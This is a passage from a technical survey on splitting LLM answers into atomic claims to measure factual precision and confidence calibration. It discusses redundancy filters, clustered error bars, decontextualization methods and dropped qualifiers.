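Overlapping claims often form a chain in which each claim contains the one before. From one sentence about Napoleon's last home, SAFE extracted that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If only the last claim is false, three of the four are still true, but if the house is not a museum at all, only the first is true. Repetition can therefore raise or lower a score, as *MedScore* (2025) notes for medical answers.

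Deleting identical claims barely reduces the number of claims. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) removed exact duplicates within each sentence from the output of four decomposers, which cut the total by 0.6%, from 73,681 claims to 73,229. Finding restatements requires comparing meanings. *DecMetrics* (2025) groups claims if one entails the other and treats a list with few groups as redundant. *TriQua* (2026) counts each repeated unit of information once, which brought its total closer to the number of facts that human annotators listed.

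### Selecting unique and informative claims

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, showed how far trivial and repeated claims can inflate factual precision, the quantity that FActScore measures. They also built a filter, Core, that sits between the decomposer and the verifier. It treats the choice of claims as an optimization problem. Each claim $i$ has a weight $w_i$ and a variable $x_i$, which is 1 if the filter keeps the claim and 0 if it drops it:

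$$\max \sum_i w_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i p_i x_i \le 0, \qquad x_i + x_j \le 1 \ \text{ if } i \text{ entails } j \text{ or } j \text{ entails } i$$

The last condition removes repetition, because the filter can't keep two claims if one entails the other. The condition on $p_i$ limits how many claims made up by the decomposer the filter can keep. For a required share $p$ of faithful claims, $p_i$ is $p - 1$ if the original passage entails the claim and $p$ if it doesn't. With $p = 0.8$, a faithful claim adds −0.2 to the sum and an unfaithful one adds 0.8, so the filter needs four faithful claims for each unfaithful one it keeps.

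The weights deal with triviality. Jiang and colleagues wrote a list of "bleached" claims that hold for almost anyone with a biography, such as "X is a person", "X breathes" and "X is famous". A claim's weight is its surprisal given this list $H$:

$$w(c) = -\log P(c \mid H)$$

In practice, a language model estimates the claim's probability given each bleached claim separately, and the filter uses the lowest surprisal as the claim's weight. If "Lindqvist has some abilities" has a probability of 0.98, its weight is 0.02, whereas "Lindqvist won the Berg Medal in 1998", with a probability of 0.01, has a weight of 4.6. Subtracting a small constant from every weight makes the weights of the most trivial claims negative, so the filter drops those claims.

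The weights also affect granularity. With equal weights, the filter keeps as many claims as it can, so it selects the finest split. With surprisal weights, it keeps a merged claim instead of its two parts if the merged claim weighs more than the parts combined. In a chain like the one about Longwood House, it keeps the most specific claim, which is also the one most likely to be false. If one detail in that claim is wrong, the model gets no credit for the rest of the chain. Core can therefore reduce repetition but reintroduce the merged-claim problem described earlier.

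To test the filter, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned two models, Mistral-7B and the much older GPT-2, to write biographies made of trivial facts or of one easy fact repeated in different words. They compared these with Mistral's ordinary biographies:

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, trivial facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
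| GPT-2, trivial facts | 82.2% | 0.68% |
| GPT-2, repeated facts | 35.4% | 5.35% |

Without the filter, GPT-2 scored 28 points higher for writing trivialities than Mistral did for writing real biographies. Repetition helped GPT-2 less, probably because a model must state at least one correct fact about a person before repeating it can raise the score. In another test, the researchers falsified about half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies and then added trivial or repetitive sentences. Fewer than ten such sentences raised the falsified biographies above the originals on FActScore, but with Core the falsified biographies never scored higher than the originals.

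These were deliberate attacks, and Core's effect on ordinary text was smaller, at 4 points for biographies and 12 for medical answers, which scored 83.4% without the filter and 71.3% with it. The result also depends on how well the models inside Core judge entailment and surprise. Jiang and colleagues did not measure confidence, so the effect on calibration is an inference. Removing trivial claims would lower average confidence along with accuracy. ECE would rise only if the remaining claims were worse calibrated than the removed ones, as in the worked example.

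### Generic claims at the beginning and end

One experiment with real confidence scores suggests that generic claims affect them. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* divides the claims in each answer into five equal parts by position and finds that average sampling consistency is lowest in the middle. The paper proposes that models open and close with general statements, such as that a person is famous or made a significant impact in his field, and that new samples often repeat them. In the middle, each sample contains different details from the person's life, so fewer samples support any one detail.

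When the researchers asked the models to assess their own claims, confidence instead fell steadily from beginning to end. This matches the FActScore biographies, in which later facts tended to be less accurate. The rise in sampling consistency at the end could mean that the closing claims are safe generalities or that the method is overconfident there. Average confidence by position cannot distinguish these possibilities, so the first remains a hypothesis. A direct test would be to remove the generic claims and check whether the dip disappears.

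If the explanation is right, part of a high AUROC for sampling consistency may come from separating trivial claims like "she is famous" from claims about dates and places. That doesn't help a reader decide which of two dates to doubt.

### Why more claims do not mean more evidence

Repeated and related claims also make results look more precise than they are. The usual standard error, which measures how much an average would vary from one sample to another, shrinks with the square root of the number of observations and assumes that they are independent. Claims from the same answer are not independent. For example, a model that confuses two people with the same name will get many facts wrong at once.

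Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes the same problem in reading tests that ask several questions about each passage, and recommends clustered standard errors:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_c \sum_{i \neq j} d_{c,i} \, d_{c,j}}$$

Here $SE$ is the usual standard error, $n$ the total number of items, and $d_{c,i}$ the amount by which the score of item $i$ in cluster $c$ differs from the overall average. The added term compares every pair of items within a cluster and is positive if they tend to be right or wrong together. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, about three times the usual 0.44. On another reading test, RACE-H, the two differed by only 10%, so the size of the correction has to be calculated from the data.

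For claims, the natural cluster is the answer, since researchers choose which people or topics to ask about and the claims follow from that choice. A formula from survey statistics, the design effect, gives a rough idea of the loss. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, states it as

$$DEFF = 1 + \rho(\bar{n} - 1)$$

where $\bar{n}$ is the average number of items per cluster and $\rho$ the correlation between items in the same cluster. Take 100 biographies with 30 claims each, 70% of them true, and assume a correlation of 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 0.2 × 29 = 6.8, so the 3,000 claims carry about as much information as 441 independent ones. The 95% interval for accuracy is about ±4.3 percentage points, whereas the usual formula gives ±1.6.

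Now suppose a decomposer writes every claim twice in different words. The usual formula is then applied to 6,000 observations and gives a narrower interval of ±1.2 points, although the researcher has learned nothing new. This error is especially likely to mislead when comparing two decomposers, because the one that repeats more claims will also seem to give the more precise result. For comparing two models on the same questions, Miller recommends analyzing the difference on each question. The same approach would work for two decomposers, with one difference per answer.

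Dependence between claims affects the ECE itself as well as its error bars. Because the ECE adds up absolute gaps, chance alone keeps it above zero, even for perfectly calibrated scores. Consider a bin of 300 claims with confidence 0.7 and a true probability of 0.7. If the claims are independent, the average gap due to chance is about 0.02. If they come from ten answers, 30 from each, with the same correlation of 0.2, the average gap is about 0.055. Well-calibrated scores can therefore look miscalibrated in a small study with many claims per answer.

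The formula for a clustered standard error applies to averages such as accuracy, so ECE and AUROC need another method, such as the bootstrap, which recomputes the measure on many random resamples of the data. The software library *evalci* (2026) resamples whole clusters instead of single items, which preserves the dependence within each cluster. Clustering is less reliable with few answers. *GYROval* gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that standard intervals, including clustered ones, can fail in small evaluations. That warning applies to thirty biographies even if they yield thousands of claims, because the claims form only thirty clusters.

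### Opinions and claims that no search can settle

FActScore's prompt turns everything in a text into claims, which suits biographies better than advice or stories. SAFE's claims included "I am 1000% better" and "My grandpa assembled a TV." No source can confirm either, so a verifier will probably mark both as unsupported, and a calibration test will then count them as errors.

Song and colleagues built VeriScore to extract only verifiable claims, which they define as describing a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. They give a language model one sentence at a time with its neighbors and instruct it to ignore advice, fiction and subjective opinion. GPT-4 extracted 2.08 claims per sentence from biographies, 0.92 from general chatbot conversations, and 0.03 from stories. Three annotators compared VeriScore's lists with SAFE's and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360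 judgments. However, the annotators had been told to choose the list with the least unverifiable content, which VeriScore was designed to produce.

Even claims that look verifiable are often hard to check. When people compared 320 of VeriScore's claims with Google Search results, they found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. Some of the inconclusive claims were too vague, and for others the search results didn't mention one part of the claim or the connection between its parts. Because contradictions were rare, Song and colleagues merged them with the inconclusive cases into one label, "unsupported".

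That decision matters much more for calibration than for ranking models by factuality. If inconclusive claims count as false, 55% of the 320 claims are true. If the researcher drops them, 95% are true (176 of 185). A model with an average confidence of 0.85 would be overconfident by 30 points on the first count and underconfident by 10 on the second. The actual share of true claims could lie anywhere from 55% to 97%, depending on how many of the inconclusive ones are true. An ECE computed from such labels measures whether confidence predicts that a search will find support, rather than whether it predicts that the claim is true.

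### Measuring what the decomposer leaves out

A decomposer that leaves out opinions may also omit facts. Metropolitansky and Larson measured this with element-level coverage. They break each sentence into pieces of information, mark each piece as verifiable or not, and check whether the extracted claims contain it. Their example is "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes." One decomposer extracts the two numbers. Another extracts that the flag is iconic and that it has numerous stars and stripes, which keeps the opinion but omits both checkable facts.

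They applied the measure to answers from Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that draws on web search. They compared decomposers including their own, Claimify, which also skips sentences it cannot disambiguate, and DnD, a later decomposer by Wanner and colleagues.

| Decomposer | Claims | Verifiable elements covered | Unverifiable elements not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DnD | 27,717 | 92.2% | 19.5% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 87.4% | 26.2% |
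| Claimify | 12,406 | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 56.1% | 96.9% |

SAFE wrote almost twice as many claims as Claimify but covered the same share of verifiable information, so the extra claims must be opinions, overlapping claims and finer splits. VeriScore excluded almost all opinions but missed nearly half of the verifiable elements. It returned no claims for about a third of the sentences that human annotators considered verifiable. GPT-4o did both the extraction and the grading in this comparison. Reviewers who checked 80 sentences by hand agreed with 97% of its coverage labels.

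The effect of these omissions on calibration depends on which claims go missing, and coverage figures alone don't show that. Suppose an answer contains 60 facts with confidence 0.9, of which 54 are true, and 40 facts with confidence 0.7, of which 20 are true. The ECE for the full list is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. If a decomposer missed facts at random, the expected ECE would stay at roughly 0.08, but the estimate would be less precise. If it missed the 40 facts with confidence 0.7, perhaps because they were in long, complicated sentences, the ECE would be zero.

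Facts can also be missing because the model never wrote them. A model that makes only a few safe statements can be perfectly calibrated and of little use. *Beyond Precision* (2026) addresses this by comparing an answer with a list of important facts from retrieved documents. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) shows that a model's confidence can influence what it writes, which affects the claims available to the decomposer. When the researchers marked unreliable steps in a model's reasoning as reliable, its answers became much longer, and the opposite change made them shorter.

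### Claims taken from a reasoning trace

Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before the final answer. If the decomposer also processes these steps, the claims it extracts from them can far outnumber those in the answer. When Abbasli and colleagues extracted claims from the full trace of DeepSeek-R1, they got many intermediate claims with poorly calibrated confidence, and averaging over all the claims diluted the signal from the final answer. They recommend extracting claims only from the final answer and report that this gives a consistent improvement, but they provide no figures.

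If an answer has four claims with an average confidence of 0.9 and its trace has forty steps with an average of 0.5, the overall average is 0.54, and the trace accounts for 91% of the weight in any calibration measure that weights claims equally. Some of those steps may not be assertions. A model might write "suppose the capital is Sydney" and reject the idea two lines later, but a decomposer could turn the supposition into a false claim.

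There is also no obvious way to divide a trace into units. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that traces lack clean boundaries between steps, that the steps differ in importance, and that a second sample may follow entirely different steps. To limit computation, its method scores at most 20 steps per trace, always including the first and the last. This cap also limits the weight a very long trace can have.

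Leaving out the trace makes sense if readers see only the answer. It makes less sense for someone who wants to find the step where a calculation went wrong, or for research such as *Think Through Uncertainty*, in which the model learns to state its confidence in the claims it reasons with. Those uses need a calibration result for the steps, separate from the one for the answer.

### What a filter does to the result

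The case for filtering claims is strong when researchers use scores to compare models or decomposers. Without a filter, a model can improve its score by padding its answers, and a decomposer can improve the score even if the answers stay the same. Opinions have no correct label, so keeping them adds noise that no confidence method could remove.

The main objection to filtering is that it changes which claims the calibration result applies to. Whether a claim is trivial also depends on the reader. A colleague of Lindqvist would find it obvious that she was Swedish, but someone tracing her family would find it useful. Metropolitansky and Larson decline to rank claims by how much they deserve checking because they consider such judgments subjective. Core's users choose the list of bleached claims, so two researchers with different lists would test calibration on different claims. Core also favors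 surprising claims, which may select for false ones, since a made-up detail can be as surprising as a real one.

The problem has practical consequences when a researcher adjusts confidence scores to fit the data. In the earlier example, ten substantive claims, half of them true, and ten trivial claims, all true, each have confidence 0.8. An adjustment fitted to the full list would change 0.8 to 0.75, which is far too high for the substantive claims. An adjustment fitted to the filtered list would change 0.8 to 0.5, which is right for the substantive claims but would also give "Mara Lindqvist is a person" only a 50% chance of being true. A tool that displays confidence beside every statement needs scores that are accurate for both groups, so its developers should report calibration separately for the claims a filter keeps and the claims it removes, with the number of claims in each group.

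## Context lost when a claim stands alone

A claim is hard to score if it no longer shows whom or what it is about. For example, a model might write, "Mara Lindqvist trained under Elsa Brandt. In 1998 she won the Berg Medal," and the decomposer might extract "She won the medal." The scoring method and the verifier may then interpret "she" and "the medal" differently. The confidence could be the probability that Lindqvist won the Berg Medal, while the label records whether Brandt won a different medal.

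Such mix-ups distort a calibration test in a predictable way. Suppose a model gives confidence $p$ to a group of claims and a share $p$ of them is true, so its calibration is perfect. For a random fraction $q$ of the claims, the verifier checks a different proposition, and a share $r$ of those propositions is true. The gap between confidence and measured accuracy is then

$$p - [(1-q)p + qr] = q(p - r)$$

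With $q = 0.2$ and $r = 0.5$, claims with confidence 0.9 have a measured accuracy of 0.82, and claims with confidence 0.2 have a measured accuracy of 0.26. The model's high scores look overconfident and its low scores underconfident, although it made no calibration error. The AUROC also falls, because some labels are unrelated to the scored claims.

The usual remedy is decontextualization, which means rewriting a claim so that a reader can understand it without the surrounding text. For example, "She won the medal" becomes "Mara Lindqvist won the Berg Medal." Deciding how much context to add is usually harder than in this example.

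### What a lone claim can lack

| Missing information | Text of the answer | Claim alone |
|---|---|---|
| Who a pronoun refers to | Mara Lindqvist trained under Elsa Brandt. In 1998 she won the Berg Medal. | She won the medal. |
| Which person has the name | Mara Lindqvist was a chemist. Lindqvist died in 2011. | Mara Lindqvist died in 2011. |
| Time or place | The 1990s were her best years. Her laboratory was the largest in Sweden. | Lindqvist's laboratory was the largest in Sweden. |
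| How two sentences are related | She lost her post in 1987. As a result, she moved to Oslo. | Lindqvist lost her post in 1987. Lindqvist moved to Oslo. |

An ambiguous name is harder to notice than an unresolved pronoun because the claim looks complete, and a search for the name may find a different Mara Lindqvist. A claim without its time or place can also look complete. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a podcast episode about electric vehicles in which a guest, John Smith, supports government regulations. Given only the claim "John Smith supports government regulations", a verifier might find that he opposes regulation of AI or healthcare and label the claim false, though this evidence doesn't contradict the original sentence.

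Some missing context is harmless. Consider the claim that "the court" halted the Florida recount and so helped secure Bush's presidency. It doesn't name the court, but only the United States Supreme Court fits. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore argue that missing context is a problem for fact-checking only if restoring it would change the verdict.

Splitting text into claims also loses the relations between sentences. Both Lindqvist claims in the last row can be true even if she moved to Oslo for some other reason. Neither claim contains "as a result", so the causal statement receives no confidence score or label. Replacing pronouns and adding descriptions doesn't restore the causal statement.

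### True facts that form a false biography

A paragraph can mislead readers even if a source supports every claim in it. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives the example of a biography of Dick Hanley in which he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. A swimmer named Dick Hanley was born in 1936, and an American football figure of the same name died in 1970. Wikipedia supports both facts, so the biography has a FActScore of 100%, but readers will think both dates belong to one man.

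To find out how often this happens, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the articles that share a name. Each name had 4.6 such articles on average. For each name, they gave language models five retrieved Wikipedia passages and asked for a biography based only on those passages.

Their corrected measure, D-FActScore, sorts the facts into groups before checking them. Two facts belong to the same group if a reader without outside knowledge might think they describe the same person. The method then finds the Wikipedia page that best matches each group and checks every fact in the group against that page alone:

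$$\text{D-FS}(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{i} \sum_{a \in A_{y,i}} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C_i^*]$$

Here $A_{y,i}$ is the $i$-th group of facts in answer $y$ and $C_i^*$ is the page matched to it. Human annotators applied both measures to 100 biographies from each of three models:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would distinguish | People the facts describe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
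| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu-v2-13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

The last two columns are averages per biography. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person, while Llama nearly always wrote as if there were only one person. Llama scores above Tulu on FActScore but below it on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee attribute Llama's high FActScore to how well it copies sentences from the retrieved passages.

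Chiang and Lee did not measure confidence, but the labels imply a large effect. If a scoring method gave Llama's claims an average confidence of 0.95, it would match the FActScore labels almost exactly and exceed the D-FActScore labels by 17 points. A method given only "Dick Hanley died in 1970" cannot detect the error, because the sentence is true of someone with that name. The gap would be much smaller for ordinary biographies, because they chose names they knew were ambiguous.

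Grouping also misses some errors. When GPT-3.5 formed the groups automatically, Llama's D-FActScore was 86.4%, eight points above the human result, so the automatic version missed some of the mixing. Neither version checks how facts relate to one another. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, so both measures would give the sentence a perfect score.

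### How much context to add

*Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) proposes two criteria for a claim that has to stand alone. The first, decontextuality, requires the rewritten claim to be true in exactly the same circumstances as the original claim in its context. If a biography of the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson calls her "she", the rewritten claim has to specify the footballer, because evidence about another Ann Jansson could seem to confirm a claim that gives only the name.

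The second criterion, minimality, limits the additions. Let $M$ be the set of rewritten versions that meet the first criterion and $E(m)$ the set of documents that fully support version $m$. The best version is the one with the most supporting documents:

$$m^* = \arg\max_{m \in M} |E(m)|$$

"Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" is better than a version that adds her date of birth and her club, because many documents about her won't mention those details. A claim that meets both criteria is a "molecular fact".

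A decomposer should add context sparingly because each added detail can be wrong. If Lindqvist won the Berg Medal but did not train under Brandt, then "Mara Lindqvist, who trained under Elsa Brandt, won the Berg Medal" is false because it merges a true claim with a false one. And if the decomposer adds "the Norwegian chemist" to thirty claims about Lindqvist, who was Swedish, a strict verifier will reject all thirty for one error.

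Gunjal and Durrett use GPT-4 Turbo to produce molecular facts in two stages. In the first, the model identifies the main subject of the claim and lists any other people or things with that name. If there are several, it chooses a type of information that would tell them apart, such as profession, birth year or location. In the second stage, the model takes a detail of that type from the answer and adds it to the claim. For the broadcaster Charles Osgood, who shares his name with a psychologist, the revised claim begins "Charles Osgood, the commentator". The method assumes that only one name in each claim is ambiguous. It also depends on the model's knowledge, so it will probably miss obscure people who share a name.

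Their first experiment tested the harm from adding too much context to a claim. They took 812 claims from ChatGPT answers and rewrote them with two other methods, a simple prompt and the more restrictive prompt from SAFE. An entailment model picked out the rewritten claims that contained at least two of the answer's atomic facts. For each of these, GPT-4 Turbo wrote an article supporting every fact in the answer except one that the rewriting had added to the claim. If the article supported the original claim but not the rewritten one, the added fact had changed the verdict.

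This happened to 13.4% of all claims with the simple prompt and 3.9% with SAFE's. Some of the additions were necessary, such as adding "In the US" to "All taxes must be paid by April 15". Gunjal and Durrett excluded those cases by hand, which left 9.6% and 1.7%. In biographies with 30 claims each, that would be about three claims per biography with the simple prompt and one in every two biographies with SAFE's. These rates show how many claims are vulnerable, since the articles were designed to omit the added fact and real evidence might include it. The experiment did not include the two-stage method.

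The second experiment tested the opposite problem, adding too little context. It used 726 claims from Chiang and Lee's biographies and gave the verifier the Wikipedia pages of everyone who shared the subject's name. A verdict counted as correct only if it agreed with the human label and, for a supported claim, was based on the right person's page.

| Version of the claim | Accuracy, all claims | Accuracy, unsupported claims | Average length in words |
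|---|---|---|---|
| Not rewritten | 68.7% | 22.4% | 7.6 |
| SAFE's prompt | 73.4% | 31.9% | 9.9 |
| Molecular facts | 74.7% | 38.8% | 15.0 |
| Simple prompt | 76.2% | 33.6% | 15.6 |

All three kinds of rewriting helped. The simple prompt had the highest overall accuracy, and molecular facts did best on unsupported claims, though the verifier still accepted about 61% of those. The main evidence for preferring molecular facts to the simple prompt is a manual check of 25 claims, in which 13 molecular facts were both unambiguous and free of unnecessary detail, compared with six claims from SAFE's prompt and four from the simple one.

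On real claims, molecular facts reduced one type of error but increased another. Without rewriting, 16.2% of all claims were supported but matched more than one person's page. Molecular facts reduced this to 9.2%. But supported claims that matched no page rose from 1.8% to 4.8%, as one would expect if some added details were wrong or missing from the evidence.

Accuracy was lowest where a biography switched from one person to another without any indication. Rewriting the first claim about the second person with the simple prompt or SAFE's prompt gave lower accuracy than leaving it unchanged. Molecular facts did somewhat better than both prompts, and claims rewritten with correct descriptions from Wikipedia did much better still. Gunjal and Durrett ran this analysis with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, so a current model might handle the switch better.

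### Showing the verifier the claim and its context

*DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) keeps the short claim and supplies its context separately. Its decomposer, DnD, produces a list of short claims and a list of the same claims rewritten to stand alone, both at once. The verifier receives both versions of a claim along with the source document, and is told to judge only the short version and use the rewritten one as context.

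A claim about the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera shows why it helps to give a verifier both the short claim and a version rewritten to add context. The short claim is "He began his wrestling career." The rewritten version adds a supposed real name that belongs to a different wrestler, so the verifier rejects it. When given both versions, the verifier accepts the short claim despite the wrong name.

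Wanner and colleagues tested this on the FActScore biographies. DnD produced 36 claims per biography, and the share that the verifier accepted depended on how it received them:

| Input to the verifier | Claims accepted |
|---|---|
| Short claim | 35.9% |
| Rewritten claim | 47.7% |
| Short claim with the rewritten claim as context | 51.6% |

The answers and the facts in them are the same in all three rows. If the average confidence in these claims were 0.50, the model would look overconfident by 14 percentage points with the first set of labels, overconfident by two with the second, and underconfident by two with the third.

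Replacing the short claims with the rewritten ones changed about 19% of the verdicts, mostly from false to true. In nearly half of the changes to true, the rewrite had replaced a pronoun. For example, the verifier rejected "She has appeared in several television series" but accepted the same claim when it named Susan Sarandon. In one of the much rarer changes from true to false, the verifier accepted that a sitcom "featured Matthew Perry as a lead actor" until the rewrite named the sitcom as *The Matt Payne Show*.

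Context therefore raised scores here but lowered them in Chiang and Lee's experiment, probably because the evidence differed. Each FActScore biography has one reference page, for the right person, so a vague claim is more likely to be rejected than wrongly accepted. Chiang and Lee's annotators had pages for several people with the same name, so a vague claim could match the wrong one. Missing context can make a model look either overconfident or underconfident.

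When Wanner and colleagues added the rewritten claim as context, 16.5% of the short claims' verdicts changed to true and only 0.5% changed to false. This doesn't prove that the verdicts became more accurate, because they were compared with one another, not with human labels. Many of the new verdicts must be right, since a pronoun gives the verifier little to check. But the verifier was a small Llama model with 7 billion parameters, and a weak verifier might also accept a claim more readily after reading it twice.

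### Declining to extract ambiguous sentences

All these methods assume that the answer contains the missing context. When it doesn't, a decomposer that has to produce a claim can only guess. Metropolitansky and Larson's decomposer, Claimify, is designed to leave out sentences whose missing context can't be found in the answer.

Claimify processes an answer sentence by sentence, with the question and some neighboring sentences as context. A language model first removes anything unverifiable, then looks for two kinds of ambiguity. Referential ambiguity concerns what a word or phrase refers to, such as "they", "the policy" and "next year" in "They will update the policy next year." Structural ambiguity concerns how the parts of a sentence fit together. For example, one of the Microsoft Copilot answers used to test Claimify mentions "the announcement of the winning project by Ryo Taniguchi",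 which could mean that Taniguchi announced the project or created it.

Claimify resolves an ambiguity only if a group of readers would probably agree on the right interpretation, given the question and the context. It then rewrites the sentence and splits it into claims. It puts inferred information in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", because inferences are less reliable than what the sentence states. If any ambiguity remains, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including the parts that are clear. For example, it dropped a sentence about solar power partly because "10 years from now" had no starting date, and so lost the checkable statement that solar power emits no greenhouse gas.

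For calibration, this rule avoids labels that belong to the wrong interpretation, but it leaves part of the answer unscored. A tool that shows confidence beside each statement would have to mark the ambiguous sentences as unscored or score each interpretation separately. Metropolitansky and Larson did not test how accurately Claimify detects ambiguity. They object to the molecular-facts method because it always resolves an ambiguous name and relies on the model's own knowledge to do so. This objection applies mainly to the method's first stage, since the second takes the added detail from the answer.

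"Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims," the paper that introduced the decomposer Claimify, tested whether missing context affected verdicts. It used a model to add as much context as possible to each claim, then ran separate searches for the short and full versions. The verdict changed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims, depending on the decomposer and the search engine. Claimify had the lowest rate with both search engines, but by less than two percentage points. Some of the changes may reflect different search results or a false detail in the longer version, so the figures don't measure lost context alone.

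In another 7% to 10% of cases, the search supported both versions, but the evidence for the short version did not support the full one. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "Miller has been described as an architect", taken from a sentence about the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. A search could confirm this claim with a page about a building designer named Miller. The label would then be correct by luck, and a calibration test would not reveal the mistake.

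### Confidence with and without context

The studies discussed so far measured verdicts, while *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* measures confidence directly. It compares P(True) scores from three small models with and without context. P(True) is the probability a model gives to the word "True" when asked about a claim from its own answer. The context was either the passage the claim came from or the prompt that produced it. The labels were the same with and without context, so any change in calibration comes from the confidence scores.

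The claims came from biographies, from answers to questions on 38 topics (LongFact), and from answers about people and things that users had discussed with chatbots (WildHallu). This table gives the ECE in percentage points, first for the claim alone and then with context:

| Model | Biographies | LongFact | WildHallu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 32.6 → 35.5 | 14.3 → 11.9 | 19.2 → 12.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 30.2 → 24.8 | 20.4 → 15.7 | 24.0 → 20.6 |
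| Qwen2-7B | 29.3 → 26.5 | 16.1 → 13.9 | 18.7 → 17.2 |

Context lowered the ECE in eight of the nine comparisons. It also improved ranking in seven, raising the AUROC by as much as 8.7 points for Mistral on LongFact, and left the AUROC unchanged in the other two.

The exception is Llama3-8B on biographies, where the ECE rose by 2.9 points while the AUROC stayed at 74.5%. Context seems to have changed the model's general level of confidence without helping it tell true claims from false ones. Its Brier score also worsened, from 0.339 to 0.358, and both values are worse than the 0.25 it would get by always guessing 0.5. Context helped the other two models on biographies, so biographies in general are not the cause.

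Context can help because the model must know what a claim is about to judge whether the claim is true. The claims in this experiment were supposed to be self-contained, so few should have had unresolved pronouns. But a topic can still show which of two people with the same name a claim is about, or which field a technical term belongs to.

The same context can also sway the judgment. A source passage usually asserts the claim being judged, and the sentences around it may have been written to fit the same mistake, as Fan and colleagues observed in biographies that begin with the wrong profession. If a passage wrongly calls Lindqvist a physicist, the claim that she published on neutron scattering will seem plausible beside it. A model that associates her with chemistry might rate the claim as unlikely if it were shown alone. The researchers evidently saw this risk, because their prompt includes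 an instruction not to use the topic to evaluate the statement, but it is unknown whether the models followed it.

The published results can't separate the two effects, partly because the prompts with and without context also have different instructions. A cleaner experiment would use the same instructions throughout and compare the claim alone, the claim with a short neutral description of its subject, and the claim with the full passage. If the description improved calibration but the full passage made it worse, the passage would be swaying the model. Until someone runs that experiment, a short description is the safer choice because it identifies the subject without repeating the claim.

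### Checking the parts against the whole

A verifier can check the parts of a claim and then return to the whole, instead of adding context to each part. SIFT, the method in Dey and Collomosse's *The Warrant Gap* (2026), does this for claims from fact-checking datasets. It divides a claim into who, what, when, where, why and how, and looks in the evidence for an exact quotation that supports or contradicts each part. It combines the results into a verdict and then checks the evidence against the full claim. If a quotation supports the whole claim, SIFT changes a negative verdict to "supported", and if one contradicts the whole claim, it reverses a positive verdict.

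The results for FEVER, a dataset of short claims about Wikipedia topics, show how much accuracy splitting can cost:

| Model | Whole claim only | Split into parts | Split, then checked against the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 88.2% | 64.6% | 84.5% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 81.7% | 69.0% | 74.7% |
| Gemma2-9B | 88.7% | 61.1% | 78.7% |

Splitting lowered accuracy in 10 of 12 cases across four datasets and three models, and the final check recovered about 53% of the loss. The rigid set of six questions caused most of the loss. When Dey and Collomosse split claims into atomic facts instead, the largest loss fell from 27.6 points to 7.4, and Gemma's accuracy on FEVER rose to 93.3%, above its score for whole claims.

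They also measured the share of "supported" verdicts whose quoted evidence entails the full claim. This measure detects patchwork support, in which documents about different events confirm different parts of a claim, much as two men's pages confirmed one biography of Dick Hanley. For atomic facts, judging each part with the full claim in view raised accuracy in nine of 12 cases but lowered this share in 11. With Gemma on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, accuracy rose from 73.9% to 84.0%, while the share fell from 52.7% to 47.4%. The models answered "supported" more often, and a larger proportion of those answers lacked evidence for the whole claim.

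The gain in accuracy matters more for a calibration test, which uses only the label, but the loss of adequate evidence may matter more to a reader who wants to see why a claim received its label. Dey and Collomosse did not measure confidence, but a similar check could score the original sentence as well as its claims. A sentence can't be more probable than any claim it entails, so if the sentence scores 0.8 and one of its claims scores 0.5, at least one of the scores is wrong, or the scoring method interpreted the claim differently when it stood alone.

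## Dropped qualifiers and altered claims

A decomposer can name the right person and still change what the answer said about her. Often it drops a qualifier, a word or phrase that limits a statement, such as a date, a condition, a source or a hedge like "probably". What happens to the claim depends on the kind of qualifier:

| Dropped | Text of the answer | Extracted claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
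| Date | Lindqvist won the Berg Medal in 1998. | Lindqvist won the Berg Medal. | Weaker |
| Date after a negative | Lindqvist published nothing after 1990. | Lindqvist published nothing. | Stronger |
| Hedge | Lindqvist was probably born in Uppsala. | Lindqvist was born in Uppsala. | Stronger |
| Condition | The infection is fatal if untreated. | The infection is fatal. | Stronger |
| Source | Her rivals said that she stole the idea. | She stole the idea. | Different |

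Splitting can weaken a claim, which makes it easier to satisfy and tends to raise both its confidence and its chance of being true. It can also make a claim stronger than what the model wrote, and an error introduced by the split may then be counted against the model.

### Why a weaker claim scores higher

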